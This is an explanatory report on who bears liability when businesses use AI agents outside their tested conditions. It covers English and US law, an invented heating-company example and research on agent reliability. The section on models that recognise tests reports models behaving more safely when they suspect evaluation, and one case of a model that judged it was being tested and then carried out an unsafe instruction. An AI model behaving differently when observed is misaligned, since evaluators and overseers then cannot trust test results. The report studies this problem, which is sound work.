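# Who is liable when an AI agent is used outside the conditions it was tested for

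## The parties, the tested conditions and an example

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, with little or no human approval of each step. The supplier usually tests an agent on certain tasks and kinds of input before selling it, but businesses often use it on others. If the agent then makes a costly mistake, the supplier can object that it never tested the agent for that use, and the business can answer that it paid for a product that should have worked. Who pays depends mostly on their contract and the kind of loss, and the rules differ by country.

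Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that lawyers have little precedent on who pays for damage by AI agents, partly because both the developer and the business using a model shape its behaviour. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and industry experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, tried to address this lack of precedent in England with a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement does not bind any court, but Whittaker, a lawyer who advised on it, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements.

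AI agents differ from other AI software in that they act. According to *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), an agent uses the information it finds to plan and act, for instance by submitting an expense claim or closing a help-desk ticket. The ability to look things up does not by itself make a system an agent. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, write that the human user sets the goal, while the system chooses how to reach it and can change its method on the way. A tester therefore cannot list in advance every route the agent may take.

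### The chain of parties

A model developer trains the general model on which the agent runs. The provider develops the agent, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. An integrator, if there is one, connects the agent to the buyer's software and data. The deployer is the business that uses the agent in its own operations or to deal with its customers. The other parties are those customers and people who have no contract with anyone in the chain but can be hurt by the agent's mistakes. One company can have several of these roles. For example, a developer that sells an agent built on its own model is also the provider.

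Sources use different terms for these parties. Reed and colleagues call the integrator the "deployer" and the business that uses the agent the "user", while the EU AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" much as this report does. According to Whittaker, the taskforce's list also includes data providers and hosting suppliers.

Model developers know how their models tend to fail but not how buyers will use them, while the business using an agent knows its own work but may know nothing about those failures. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why companies in the chain do not warn each other of risks. Companies keep information confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, and some risks arise only when several companies' components work together. This was less of a problem with older, single-purpose systems. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*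 (2025) describes how the developer and deployer often built such a system together, so both could foresee most of the harm it might do. With a general-purpose model, there are more companies between the original developer and the eventual harm.

### The heating company

The following example is invented, figures included, and serves to compare the results of different legal rules.

A British heating company pays £60,000 a year for an agent that sorts fault reports, passing urgent ones to an engineer immediately and queuing the rest. The provider tested the agent on 1,500 written reports in English about gas boilers, and it missed 3 urgent ones, or 0.2%. The company also uses the agent for transcripts of telephone calls and reports about oil boilers, neither of which the provider tested. The agent handles 1,000 of these untested kinds of report in a year and misses 40 urgent ones, or 4%.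 Each miss costs the company £10,000 on average, or £400,000 in total. In one of the 40 homes, the boiler gives off carbon monoxide and injures the householder, whose claim for damages is in addition to the £400,000.

At the tested rate, the agent would have missed 2 of the 1,000 reports, at a cost of £20,000. The additional misses cost £380,000, more than six times the annual fee. Bad luck does not explain a gap this large, because the test result of 3 misses in 1,500 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.6% for the true rate, far below 4%.

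The provider could still dispute the £380,000. Both rates are misses per report, not per emergency, so a batch with more emergencies would show a higher rate even if the agent were no worse at spotting them. Without the agent, the company would also have had to sort the calls another way, and human call handlers miss emergencies too. To work out what the untested use had cost, a court would need the number of urgent reports in each batch and an estimate of how many emergencies staff would have missed.

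### What the tested conditions consist of

Validated conditions are the circumstances in which someone tested the agent and found it acceptable. For most agents they have at least these parts:

- the task: sorting reports by urgency is one task, and telling a householder whether to switch the boiler off is another;
- the type of input: typed reports, call transcripts and photographs differ, and so do gas and oil boilers as subjects;
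- the language, including dialect and the jargon of a trade;
- the tools the agent can use, such as a calendar, a customer database or a payment system;
- the permissions it has within those tools, for example to read a booking but not to cancel it;
- money limits on what it can spend, refund or promise;
- the model version;
- the degree of human review, from a person who approves every action to one who looks at a sample each month.

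The middle items matter most when an agent handles money. The DRCF gives the example of a retailer's assistant that can change orders, apply discounts and issue vouchers within preset spending thresholds, and can hand cases over to staff. Testing this assistant with a £50 refund limit would provide poor evidence of how it behaves with a £5,000 limit, even though the software is identical.

In the heating example, only the input has changed. The step from gas to oil may look small to a heating engineer, but human intuition about which tasks are similar is an unreliable guide to how an AI agent will perform. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI performance as "jagged", meaning that leading systems do well at some hard tasks and fail at some easier ones. It adds that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which weakens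 test results as evidence even for the conditions tested. Experiments are needed to measure how much failure rates change outside tests.

The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, and it is distinct from the validated conditions. A careful provider keeps the purpose within the conditions it has tested, but nothing about the technology forces it to.

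### Four ways out of the tested conditions

The deployer may knowingly extend the use, as the heating company did when it fed the agent telephone transcripts and reports about oil boilers. This is tempting because the company has already paid for the agent and the software accepts the new input without raising an error. The provider may never hear of it. But a provider that sells to a company servicing both kinds of boiler can hardly claim that reports about oil boilers were unexpected, and several legal rules depend on whether it should have expected them. A foreseeable use that goes against the intended purpose is usually called reasonably foreseeable misuse.

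The surroundings may change without anyone noticing. Suppose the company had kept to typed reports about gas boilers, but a manufacturer brought out a boiler with new fault codes. The agent would then be outside its tested conditions, even though nobody at the company had decided to change anything. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a real trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. After a first attempt that lost money, a version with improved models and better oversight tools did substantially better in Anthropic's own offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The people running the trial knew of the move, and one case can't establish a failure rate. But the trial shows how much surroundings can matter, because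 the task had stayed the same and the main change was in the people around the machine.

Sometimes the provider updates the model, so the version in use is no longer the one that passed the test. The deployer may have had no say in the update and no warning of it. Updates can also increase the provider's exposure to liability. A&O Shearman reports in *AI liability* that the taskforce considers a company more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has pushed out updates to deal with risks of harm. The law firm finds this surprising because it seems to punish careful developers, but thinks the danger of being sued for *not* updating will probably outweigh this effect.

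Finally, the provider may have marketed the agent for uses it had not tested. If its brochure had offered an agent for "all fault reports, by any channel", the heating company would have used the agent as the provider proposed. The 40 missed emergencies and the £400,000 would be the same, but the company's legal position would be much stronger.

Real cases will mix these causes. If the provider had also changed the model in June, some of the 40 misses might come from the update and others from the oil boilers. Only dated logs of each decision could show which were which. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks an English court could draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records had helped to create the uncertainty.

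### Who answers to the injured person, and who pays in the end

The householder's injury raises two separate legal questions, which are who must compensate the householder and how the heating company and the provider ultimately divide that cost. Either company may have a claim to recover money from the other, and lawyers call this recourse.

The two answers can differ, as the taskforce's hospital example, summarised by A&O Shearman, shows. A hospital trust uses another company's diagnostic tool, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The trust can be liable even if it took every reasonable step, because the law does not let it hand over its duty to keep patients safe. It must then seek a contribution from the tool's developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the patient is still compensated and the trust bears the cost. A heating company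 may not owe its customers so strict a duty. But a householder would often still claim against the heating company first, leaving it to seek a contribution from the provider, because the householder knows the heating company and has probably never heard of the provider.

The £400,000, by contrast, has already left the heating company's account, so the only question is whether the company can recover any of it from the provider.

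Both questions draw on three bodies of law. Contract, the law of enforceable promises, is the first place to look for recourse. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) lists what such contracts typically contain, including warranties, promises about fitness for purpose, indemnities and limits on liability. For example, a model developer may exclude liability for a customer's particular use and make the customer responsible for testing. A similar clause in the provider's terms would leave the heating company to bear most or all of the £400,000. Even without one, a cap at a year's fees would limit its recovery to £60,000. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), objects that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often weaker and less able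 to prevent the harm. The provider can be left with the liability if its customers refuse such a clause but its own model developer insists on one.

A contract between the provider and the deployer does not determine what the injured person can claim, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also points out. The householder may have a servicing contract with the heating company but has none with the provider, so a claim against the provider needs a basis other than contract.

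Negligence is liability for carelessness and doesn't require a contract. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of the required standard, and that this caused a foreseeable loss. In Whittaker's summary of the taskforce's statement, the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for such harm, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model mostly is not when the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. An agent built to sort boiler faults is a narrow product, so its provider is much more likely than the model developer to be liable to the householder. The heating company is more likely still to be liable, since it chose to use the agent on reports of a kind that nobody had tested it on. A court can reduce a claimant's damages if the claimant's own fault contributed to the harm, for example if the claimant ignored the instructions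 supplied with the system. The heating company's fault would therefore count against it in a claim of its own, but would not reduce the householder's damages.

Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. Clyde & Co explain that under the revised EU Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software as a product, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the producer acted unreasonably. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes strict liability, but it probably covers software only when the software is part of a physical object. It may therefore cover an AI system inside a smart fridge, but very likely not the agent that sorts the heating company's fault reports, so a British householder would have to show that someone had been careless.

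## What controlled tests show about agents outside their tested conditions

In the heating example, the agent missed 0.2% of reports in the provider's test and 4% in untested use. A controlled experiment can show whether a change in conditions causes a rise like this. Researchers give an agent comparable tasks, change one condition at a time, and compare the results. In experiments from 2026, some changes made agents perform much worse and others had little effect, and a change that hurt one model's performance sometimes didn't affect another's.

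### Repeated runs and changed inputs

An agent may give different results on the same task even when nothing has changed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 research questions and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They turned off deliberate randomness where the model allowed it, but models that could solve a task still often failed it on another attempt. Their consistency score is (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, while one that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04.

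This limits what an expert witness can prove by rerunning a disputed case. An agent that misses a particular fault report half the time would pass a single rerun half the time, and would pass five in a row about 3% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning, made tools fail at random with 20% probability, and changed the names and formats in the tools' data. Most models handled the failures and new formats well. Rewording affected some models much more than others and did more harm on the open-ended research questions than on the airline tasks. Some departures from test conditions are therefore riskier than others. But the experiment covered only a few kinds of fault, and a tool that fails openly is easier to deal with than one that returns a believable wrong answer. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in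 which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a change similar to the heating company's switch from written reports to telephone calls. In a simulated clinic that was fully booked, the agent had to fit in urgent patients before a deadline and rebook the patients they displaced. In 12 scenarios each urgent patient gave all the facts in one call, and in 12 others the facts arrived over two to five calls. When one agent handled every caller, spreading the facts over several calls lowered Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 88.7% to 59.6%. GPT-5.6-sol's rate fell only from 96.8% to 92.6%, and Claude Opus 5's did not fall.

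A change of language can also make agents less reliable. In *SEATauBench* (2026), average success on customer-service tasks fell from 0.68 to 0.55 when the descriptions of the agent's tools were in five languages instead of only English. Most of the drop came with the second language. *BabelArena* (2026) tested five models on 699 tasks in 23 languages. In languages with fewer digital resources, a larger share of the errors involved using tools and following the steps of the task, which can do more damage than a badly worded answer. Some of the measured loss may come from poor translation, since *J-tau* (2026) notes that researchers dispute the validity of machine-translated tests.

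### Changed tools, longer tasks and new versions

*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,588 tasks in 42 fields and six successive versions of the tools for doing them. Each new version renames, splits or merges tools, but every task remains possible. The best agent completed 42.3% of the tasks it was tested on. That figure shows how hard the tasks were, but it is weak evidence of how much the tool changes lowered performance.

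A better guide is the researchers' comparison of agents that had notes on how to use the tools. GPT-5.5 completed 39.6% of tasks with notes frozen at the first version and 40.8% with up-to-date notes. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 33.9% and 36.8%. Out-of-date notes therefore lowered the success rate by only one to three percentage points. In a separate test, success rose steadily as the researchers hid irrelevant and outdated tools from the agent. A deployer that connects an agent to every tool it owns may be adding to the failures.

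Tools can also change without notice. *ProbeID* (2026) describes sending identical requests to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. Seven tools began to behave differently, although every recorded server version stayed the same. One of the seven reported current conditions, so its answers were bound to change. A company that logged only version numbers would have had no record of the changes in the other six.

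Agents fail more often on longer tasks. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the average success rate of ten models was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. Some decline is expected even at a constant error rate, because if each step fails independently with probability ε, the chance of completing T steps is (1 − ε)^T. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so at a constant error rate it would have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks four times as long. It completed 22.2%, which suggests that its error rate rose as the work went on. The three strongest models, however, still completed at least 79% of very long tasks.

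A new model version can be better on average but worse for a particular customer. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old version sorts 90 of 100 reports correctly and the new one sorts 93 correctly, including only 86 of the original 90. The other 4, or 4.4% of the 90, are negative flips. If those four reports are about the boiler that most of a company's customers own, the update has made the agent worse for that company.

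### From one agent to several

Businesses also combine agents into teams that a provider may never have tested. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team made up of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model and given the same job. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

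No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the agent team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

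The models ranked differently on a second job, building a news recommender that had to keep out misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models lost 12 to 17. Neither a test of the single agent nor a test of the team on another job would have predicted these results.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each agent kept to its own part of the work. Teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The explanation fitted the news recommender less well. Making one agent responsible for safety and giving the whole team a written safety specification closed most of the gap, but group chat and mutual review did not reliably do so. All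 the models came from Anthropic and the goals deliberately conflicted, so the 59-point figure does not estimate how often teams fail in ordinary work.

Paliskara and colleagues tested teams of agents in which each agent served a different person and all drew on a shared resource, such as a calendar or a budget. The experiments compared these teams with a single agent serving everyone in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each. When the agents served researchers who shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the single agent achieved 64%.

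In the clinic test, a few added instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The researchers told each agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. In a dispute, the provider could cite the improvement to argue that the deployer had set the team up badly, and the deployer could reply that the provider should have supplied the instructions.

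### Models that recognise tests

All these comparisons depend on models behaving in tests as they would in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

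This shows that models can recognise tests when asked. The evidence is mixed on whether they do so unprompted and then behave differently. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% when it didn't. Two other models also acted unsafely less often when they voiced this suspicion. But models rarely voiced it, and it did not appear to affect outcomes systematically. In one case, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test where the right answer was to refuse, then carried out the instruction anyway.

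The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during its developer's safety tests and during real use. The rates were similar except in one set of tests, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

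A test is weaker when the model recognises some of its cases as tests, because the measured failure rate is then an average of the rates for recognised and unrecognised cases. Suppose a model fails 24% of the time when it recognises a test and 39% when it doesn't, and it recognises half the test cases. The measured rate will be 31.5%, but the rate in real use will be close to 39%. Adding more cases of the same kind will not correct the error. Li and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a measure of how recognisable a test is alongside its results.

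### What the figures prove in the heating example

The agent missed 40 of the 1,000 untested reports, or 4%, compared with 0.2% in the provider's test. Even if its true miss rate had been 0.6%, the top of the test's confidence interval, it would have missed only 6. The share of misses attributable to the new conditions is the excess over the tested rate divided by the new rate, or (4 − 0.2)/4, which is 95%.

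That share depends on how many misses would have happened anyway. The last two rows of this table rest on invented suppositions:

| Basis of comparison | Misses expected anyway in 1,000 reports | Share due to the new conditions | Loss due to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested rate, 0.2% | 2 | 95% | £380,000 |
| The top of the confidence interval, 0.6% | 6 | 85% | £340,000 |
| The tested rate, with emergencies five times as common in the new reports | 10 | 75% | £300,000 |
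| Any comparable system would miss 3% of the new reports | 30 | 25% | £100,000 |

The small size of the provider's test therefore makes little difference. The most important assumption is that the new reports were no harder for any system. Callers ramble. They also contradict themselves and change the subject, and *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) lists both among the kinds of user "noise" that can affect an agent. If trained staff sorting the same 1,000 reports would also have missed 30 urgent ones, most of the £400,000 reflects the difficulty of the work.

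The calculation also assumes that the model version was the same, that someone counted misses equally carefully in both batches, and that the agent did as well on ordinary written reports about gas boilers as it had in the test. The last assumption could fail if the agent recognized that it was being tested and did better as a result. If its true miss rate on those reports was 2%, only half the misses are due to the new conditions. The heating company would then have a better argument that the agent was poor at the job it was sold for.

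The figures also cannot separate the effect of telephone calls from that of oil boilers, because the company introduced both. An expert could separate them by writing up the same set of emergencies in four forms (typed gas, typed oil, spoken gas and spoken oil) and running each several times on the model version in use at the time, if the provider has kept it. This would still only give miss rates. At the rate measured under the tested conditions, about 2 of the 40 misses would have happened anyway, and the statistics cannot show whether the injured householder's was one of them.

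### Whether anyone can write the boundary down

If agents can fail when conditions change, one remedy is to state in advance where they may be used. Regulators and makers of self-driving cars do this by defining an operational design domain, and a contract can specify the conditions an agent was tested for.

Rabanser and colleagues explain why this is hard for a general-purpose agent. Engineers normally state a machine's reliability for a known range of demands and surroundings. An agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list, and its effective limits change with the surrounding software, data and users. Even a limit on task length is difficult to define. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a run with 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the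 wrong person. Repeated failures can also turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a run may exceed a limit because the agent is already failing.

The best case for a written boundary is that it can list what the provider tested and exclude the rest, without describing everything an agent can do. Software outside the model can enforce parts of this list by blocking unlisted tools, capping payments or rejecting call transcripts. Rabanser and colleagues suggest research into small components of this kind, which engineers could verify even though they can't verify the agent itself. The boundary can also cover model versions. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever the provider releases a new version of its model, until the agent passes its tests again.

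The case for a boundary is stronger for a narrow product such as the heating agent. The provider could easily have written "typed reports in English about gas boilers, model version 3" and had the software reject audio transcripts. The limit would have been harder to apply to a typed report that never names the fuel, or to a gas boiler that uses new fault codes, because it would then depend on what the text means. A general-purpose agent also raises a commercial problem, because customers buy it for tasks that nobody has listed. Its provider can still record what it tested, but confining customers to the tested conditions would remove much of what they pay for.

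A written boundary would settle whether the heating company had left the tested conditions, but not whether the provider should have expected it to. Published experiments have some bearing on the second question. By late 2026, a provider could hardly claim that nobody knew changing the form of the input might raise an agent's failure rate. But the clinic experiment found a large fall in performance for one model and none for another, so the provider could not have used it to predict how well its own agent would handle telephone calls.

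Experiments provide even less evidence of what the provider promised. If its salesperson had said the agent could handle telephone calls, the 95% would be evidence of how much the heating company lost because of the broken promise. But it would be evidence that the company had caused its own loss if the instructions had forbidden calls.

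## United States warranty law

In the United States, a business that buys an AI agent can sue over a broken warranty without proving that the provider was careless. Most warranty law comes from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on the sale of goods that every state except Louisiana has enacted in some form. The buyer must show that Article 2 covers the agent and that the provider gave a warranty for the use in question. Even then, the contract may have removed the warranty or limited what the buyer can recover. Fortnow and Kim, in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*, call such terms "the biggest loophole of all".

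To compare results, suppose that the law of a US state governed the heating company's contract and that the figures stayed the same.

### Whether a hosted agent is a good

Article 2 applies to "goods", meaning things that are movable when the parties identify them to the contract. A state's general contract law governs contracts for services, and under it a supplier usually promises only reasonable care unless the contract requires more.

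American courts have mostly treated conventional software as a good. An influential early decision was *Advent Systems Ltd. v. Unisys Corp.* (1991), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. Advent had agreed to supply Unisys with software and hardware that turned engineering drawings into a database, and to provide staff for marketing, installation and training. The trial judge thought the services outweighed the products. The appeals court held that software is a good and ordered a new trial of the contract claim. It distinguished writing a program from the program once it is on a disk, comparing them to an orchestra's performance and a recording of it.

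This reasoning fits a hosted agent less well, because the provider keeps the program on its own servers and the customer gets only access. In *Marquette University v. Kuali Inc* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin considered hosted software for grant applications. Marquette lost a grant because a bug counted some budget entries twice and pushed its application over the funding limit. The university sought nearly $4.5 million and hoped to use Article 2 to avoid a contract term that limited the remedy for a broken warranty to termination and a refund of prepaid fees.

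The contract combined software with services, so the judge applied the predominant-purpose test, which determines whether a mixed contract is mainly for goods or services. Courts consider the contract's wording, the supplier's business, the relative value of the goods and services, and the parties' aims. The wording of Kuali's contract modestly favoured services, since it granted yearly access and transferred nothing permanently. The nature of Kuali's business favoured goods, because the university would have had no use for the hosting and support without the software. The judge noted that earlier decisions treating software as a good concerned programs on hardware the user controlled.

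The heating company's annual subscription has the same mixture of software, hosting and updates, and its lawyers could not confidently predict the outcome. Gottlieb (2015), in *Installation Failure*, attributes courts' inconsistent rulings on software to the test itself, which courts designed for traditional goods and services. In *Rottner v. AVG*, a case about a program for tuning up personal computers, the court also considered customisation (*Warranty Disclaimer in PC TuneUp's EULA Fails*, 2013). It rejected the argument that the contract was for services, because the seller had not designed the program to the customer's specifications. By that reasoning, a standard agent sold to many heating companies looks more like a good than one that an integrator builds for a single buyer.

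The 2022 amendments to the UCC, which states can choose to adopt, include a version of the test for mixed transactions. As Fortnow and Kim explain, Article 2 applies to the whole transaction if the sale of goods predominates. Otherwise, only the rules that relate mainly to the goods apply. This could help a buyer whose AI agent is built into a machine, but the transaction must still include some goods, and a pure subscription may not. Fortnow and Kim think standalone AI software would fall outside the definition of goods, though they note that courts sometimes apply Article 2 by analogy to other deals, such as leases.

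### What the provider stated about the agent

If Article 2 does apply, the buyer's best evidence is usually what the provider wrote or said. Under section 2-313 (*Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample*, New York State Senate), a seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact about the goods, making a promise about them, describing them, or showing a sample or model, if this becomes part of the basis of the bargain. According to the official comments, printed in the D.C. Code (1963), the seller need not intend to give a warranty and the buyer need not prove reliance on the particular statement. Opinion and praise do not count, so "the best agent on the market" probably creates no warranty. A claim that the agent "sorts fault reports from any channel" can create one because it describes what the agent does.

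Advertising can create a warranty in this way, as LexBlog notes in its account of *Rottner*, and so can technical documents. Holland & Knight (2018) describe *Prairie River v. Procura*, in which a customer complained that software did not work as promised in its documentation and claimed $800,000 in out-of-pocket costs. The court refused to dismiss the warranty claim. This early ruling decided only that the customer had a case to argue, not that the software was at fault.

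A provider's test results may also be an express warranty. If the heating company's provider had advertised that its agent missed only 0.2% of urgent reports, a much higher miss rate in ordinary use would be evidence of a broken promise. But if the advertisement had added that the test covered typed reports in English about gas boilers, the promise would arguably cover only those reports. Describing a test precisely therefore protects the provider as well as informing the buyer.

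Demonstrations raise a similar problem. Under the comments, a model that illustrates the goods is weaker evidence of a promise than a sample taken from the actual stock, particularly if the buyer's own changes impair the model. A company that saw an agent demonstrated on typed reports and then connected the agent to its telephone system would struggle to show that the provider had promised it would work on calls.

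### Ordinary and particular purposes

A seller can also give a warranty without stating one. Under section 2-314, published by the Maine Legislature as *Implied warranty*, a merchant who deals in goods of a certain kind promises that they are "merchantable", which means, among other things, that they are fit for the ordinary purposes of such goods. According to the comments to that section in the D.C. Code, the standard is what is generally acceptable in the trade, and price is an excellent guide when the intended quality is in doubt. An agent can therefore make some mistakes and still be merchantable.

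The ordinary purpose of a general-purpose agent is much less clear than that of a kettle. Ordinary purposes are those for which buyers customarily use the goods, and businesses use these agents for tasks as different as booking travel and paying invoices. If a court required acceptable work on every common task, the provider would be guaranteeing results in fields it had never examined. If the court required only a basic ability to follow instructions and use tools, most buyers would be left without a useful warranty.

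A more workable approach is to ask whether buyers of similar agents commonly used them for the task, and how well those agents performed. The provider's tested conditions would then be relevant but not decisive, and a use could become ordinary even if the provider never tested it. But there may be no trade standard, because agents can differ widely in how well they handle the same change, as the clinic experiment showed.

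The question is easier for the heating agent, which is made to sort fault reports. If most of its buyers service oil boilers as well as gas ones, sorting reports about oil boilers is probably part of its ordinary purpose. The heating company would still have to show that missing 4% of urgent reports was unacceptable by the standards of the trade, which would be difficult if comparable agents miss 3%.

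A separate warranty, under section 2-315, covers fitness for the buyer's particular purpose. It arises if, when the parties make the contract, the seller has reason to know that purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgement to select suitable goods. The comments in the D.C. Code give the example of shoes. People ordinarily use them for walking on normal ground, but a seller may know that a customer wants a particular pair for climbing mountains.

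The buyer does not have to prove that it told the seller its purpose if the circumstances made the purpose clear. But it must have relied on the seller, and a buyer who insists on a particular brand has not done so. The heating company would meet both conditions if it had explained that it serviced oil boilers and took most reports by telephone, and had asked the provider to recommend an agent. If the company had only shown oil boilers on its website, the provider would arguably have had reason to know of the purpose, but the company would have trouble proving reliance.

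Timing is another obstacle. A company that decides to add telephone calls three months into the contract cannot use that decision to show what the provider knew at the start. By the time of an annual renewal, the provider of a hosted agent may have processed hundreds of call transcripts. The company could then argue that the renewal was a new contract, made when the provider had reason to know of the use. The company would still have to explain how it had relied on the provider's judgement about a use it had chosen.

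### Disclaimers, limited remedies and causation

Providers can remove the implied warranties quite easily. Section 2-316, *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (New York State Senate, 2014), requires a written disclaimer of merchantability to be conspicuous and to use the word "merchantability". A disclaimer of fitness for a particular purpose must be written and conspicuous. The phrase "as is" normally excludes both warranties. In *Rottner*, according to LexBlog, the court dismissed the implied merchantability claim because the licence disclaimed that warranty in capital letters.

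A trial period can have a similar effect. If a buyer examines the goods or a sample as fully as it wishes, or refuses to examine them, it gets no implied warranty against defects that the examination should have revealed. A heating company that turned down a free trial using its own call transcripts could lose the warranty against errors that the trial would have exposed.

Express warranties are much harder to disclaim than implied ones. If a disclaimer cannot reasonably be reconciled with an express promise, the promise prevails. Under the D.C. Code comments on express warranties, a clause disclaiming "all warranties, express or implied" cannot reduce the seller's obligation to supply what the seller described. But a provider may be able to keep the promise out of evidence. Fortnow and Kim explain that a clause making the written contract the entire agreement, combined with a no-warranty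 clause, can defeat a claim based on what a salesperson said. The buyer is safest if the contract itself contains the description.

Even an effective warranty may be worth little if the contract limits the remedy. Section 2-719, in the New York State Senate's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*, allows a contract to restrict the buyer to a refund or repair. It also allows the parties to exclude consequential damages, which are losses caused by the product's failure, other than the product's own reduced value. Most or all of the heating company's £400,000 falls into this category. A court can refuse to enforce an exclusion that is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Courts presume that an exclusion is unconscionable if it covers personal injury from consumer goods, but not if it covers commercial losses.

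A buyer can seek other remedies when an exclusive remedy has failed of its essential purpose. The usual example, according to the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Contractual modification or limitation of remedy* (1965), is a seller that promises repairs but, after several attempts, cannot or will not complete them. A repair remedy might fail in this way if an AI agent keeps missorting calls after repeated fixes. A refund clause looks harder to challenge, because a solvent provider can always return the money.

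Even if a buyer escapes the exclusive remedy, the contract's other limits may still apply. According to the 1996 Kansas comment, the state's courts had not decided whether a separate exclusion of consequential damages survives when the main remedy fails. A federal court in Kansas held in 2020 that this failure does not revive warranties the contract disclaimed.

Finally, the broken warranty must have caused the loss. Under the comments on merchantability, a seller can defend itself by showing that the loss resulted from something that happened after delivery. The buyer's conduct also matters if the buyer kept using the goods after an examination that should have revealed the problem. Suppose the heating company reviewed its records after the first 10 misses, saw that the agent was misreading calls, and kept using it. The provider would have a good argument that the company itself caused the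 remaining 30 misses, worth £300,000.

### A limit that survived a known fault

A limit on damages can hold even when the seller knew of the fault before the sale. The Supreme Court of Washington upheld such a limit in *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000). Mortenson, a construction contractor, ordered eight copies of Timberline's bidding software in July 1993 and used it that December to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital. The same error message appeared 19 times that day, but Mortenson submitted the bid. After winning the job, it discovered that its bid was about $1.95 million lower than intended.

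An internal Timberline memo from May 1993, revealed during the lawsuit, described a bug that appeared only when four conditions coincided and concluded that this did not seem to be a major problem. Other customers had apparently encountered the same bug, and some had received a newer version.

Timberline's licence limited damages to the licence fee. The court assumed that Mortenson had never seen the licence, as Mortenson claimed, but held that it had accepted the terms by using the software, since they were on the disk packaging and in the manuals. The court also held that Timberline's silence about the bug did not make the limit unconscionable. It judged fairness as of the time of contracting, and held that defects discovered later did not invalidate a standard limit between businesses, especially for an innovative product. Justice Sanders dissented, arguing that the parties had made their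 contract when Timberline's dealer signed the purchase order, so the licence was only a proposal to change it.

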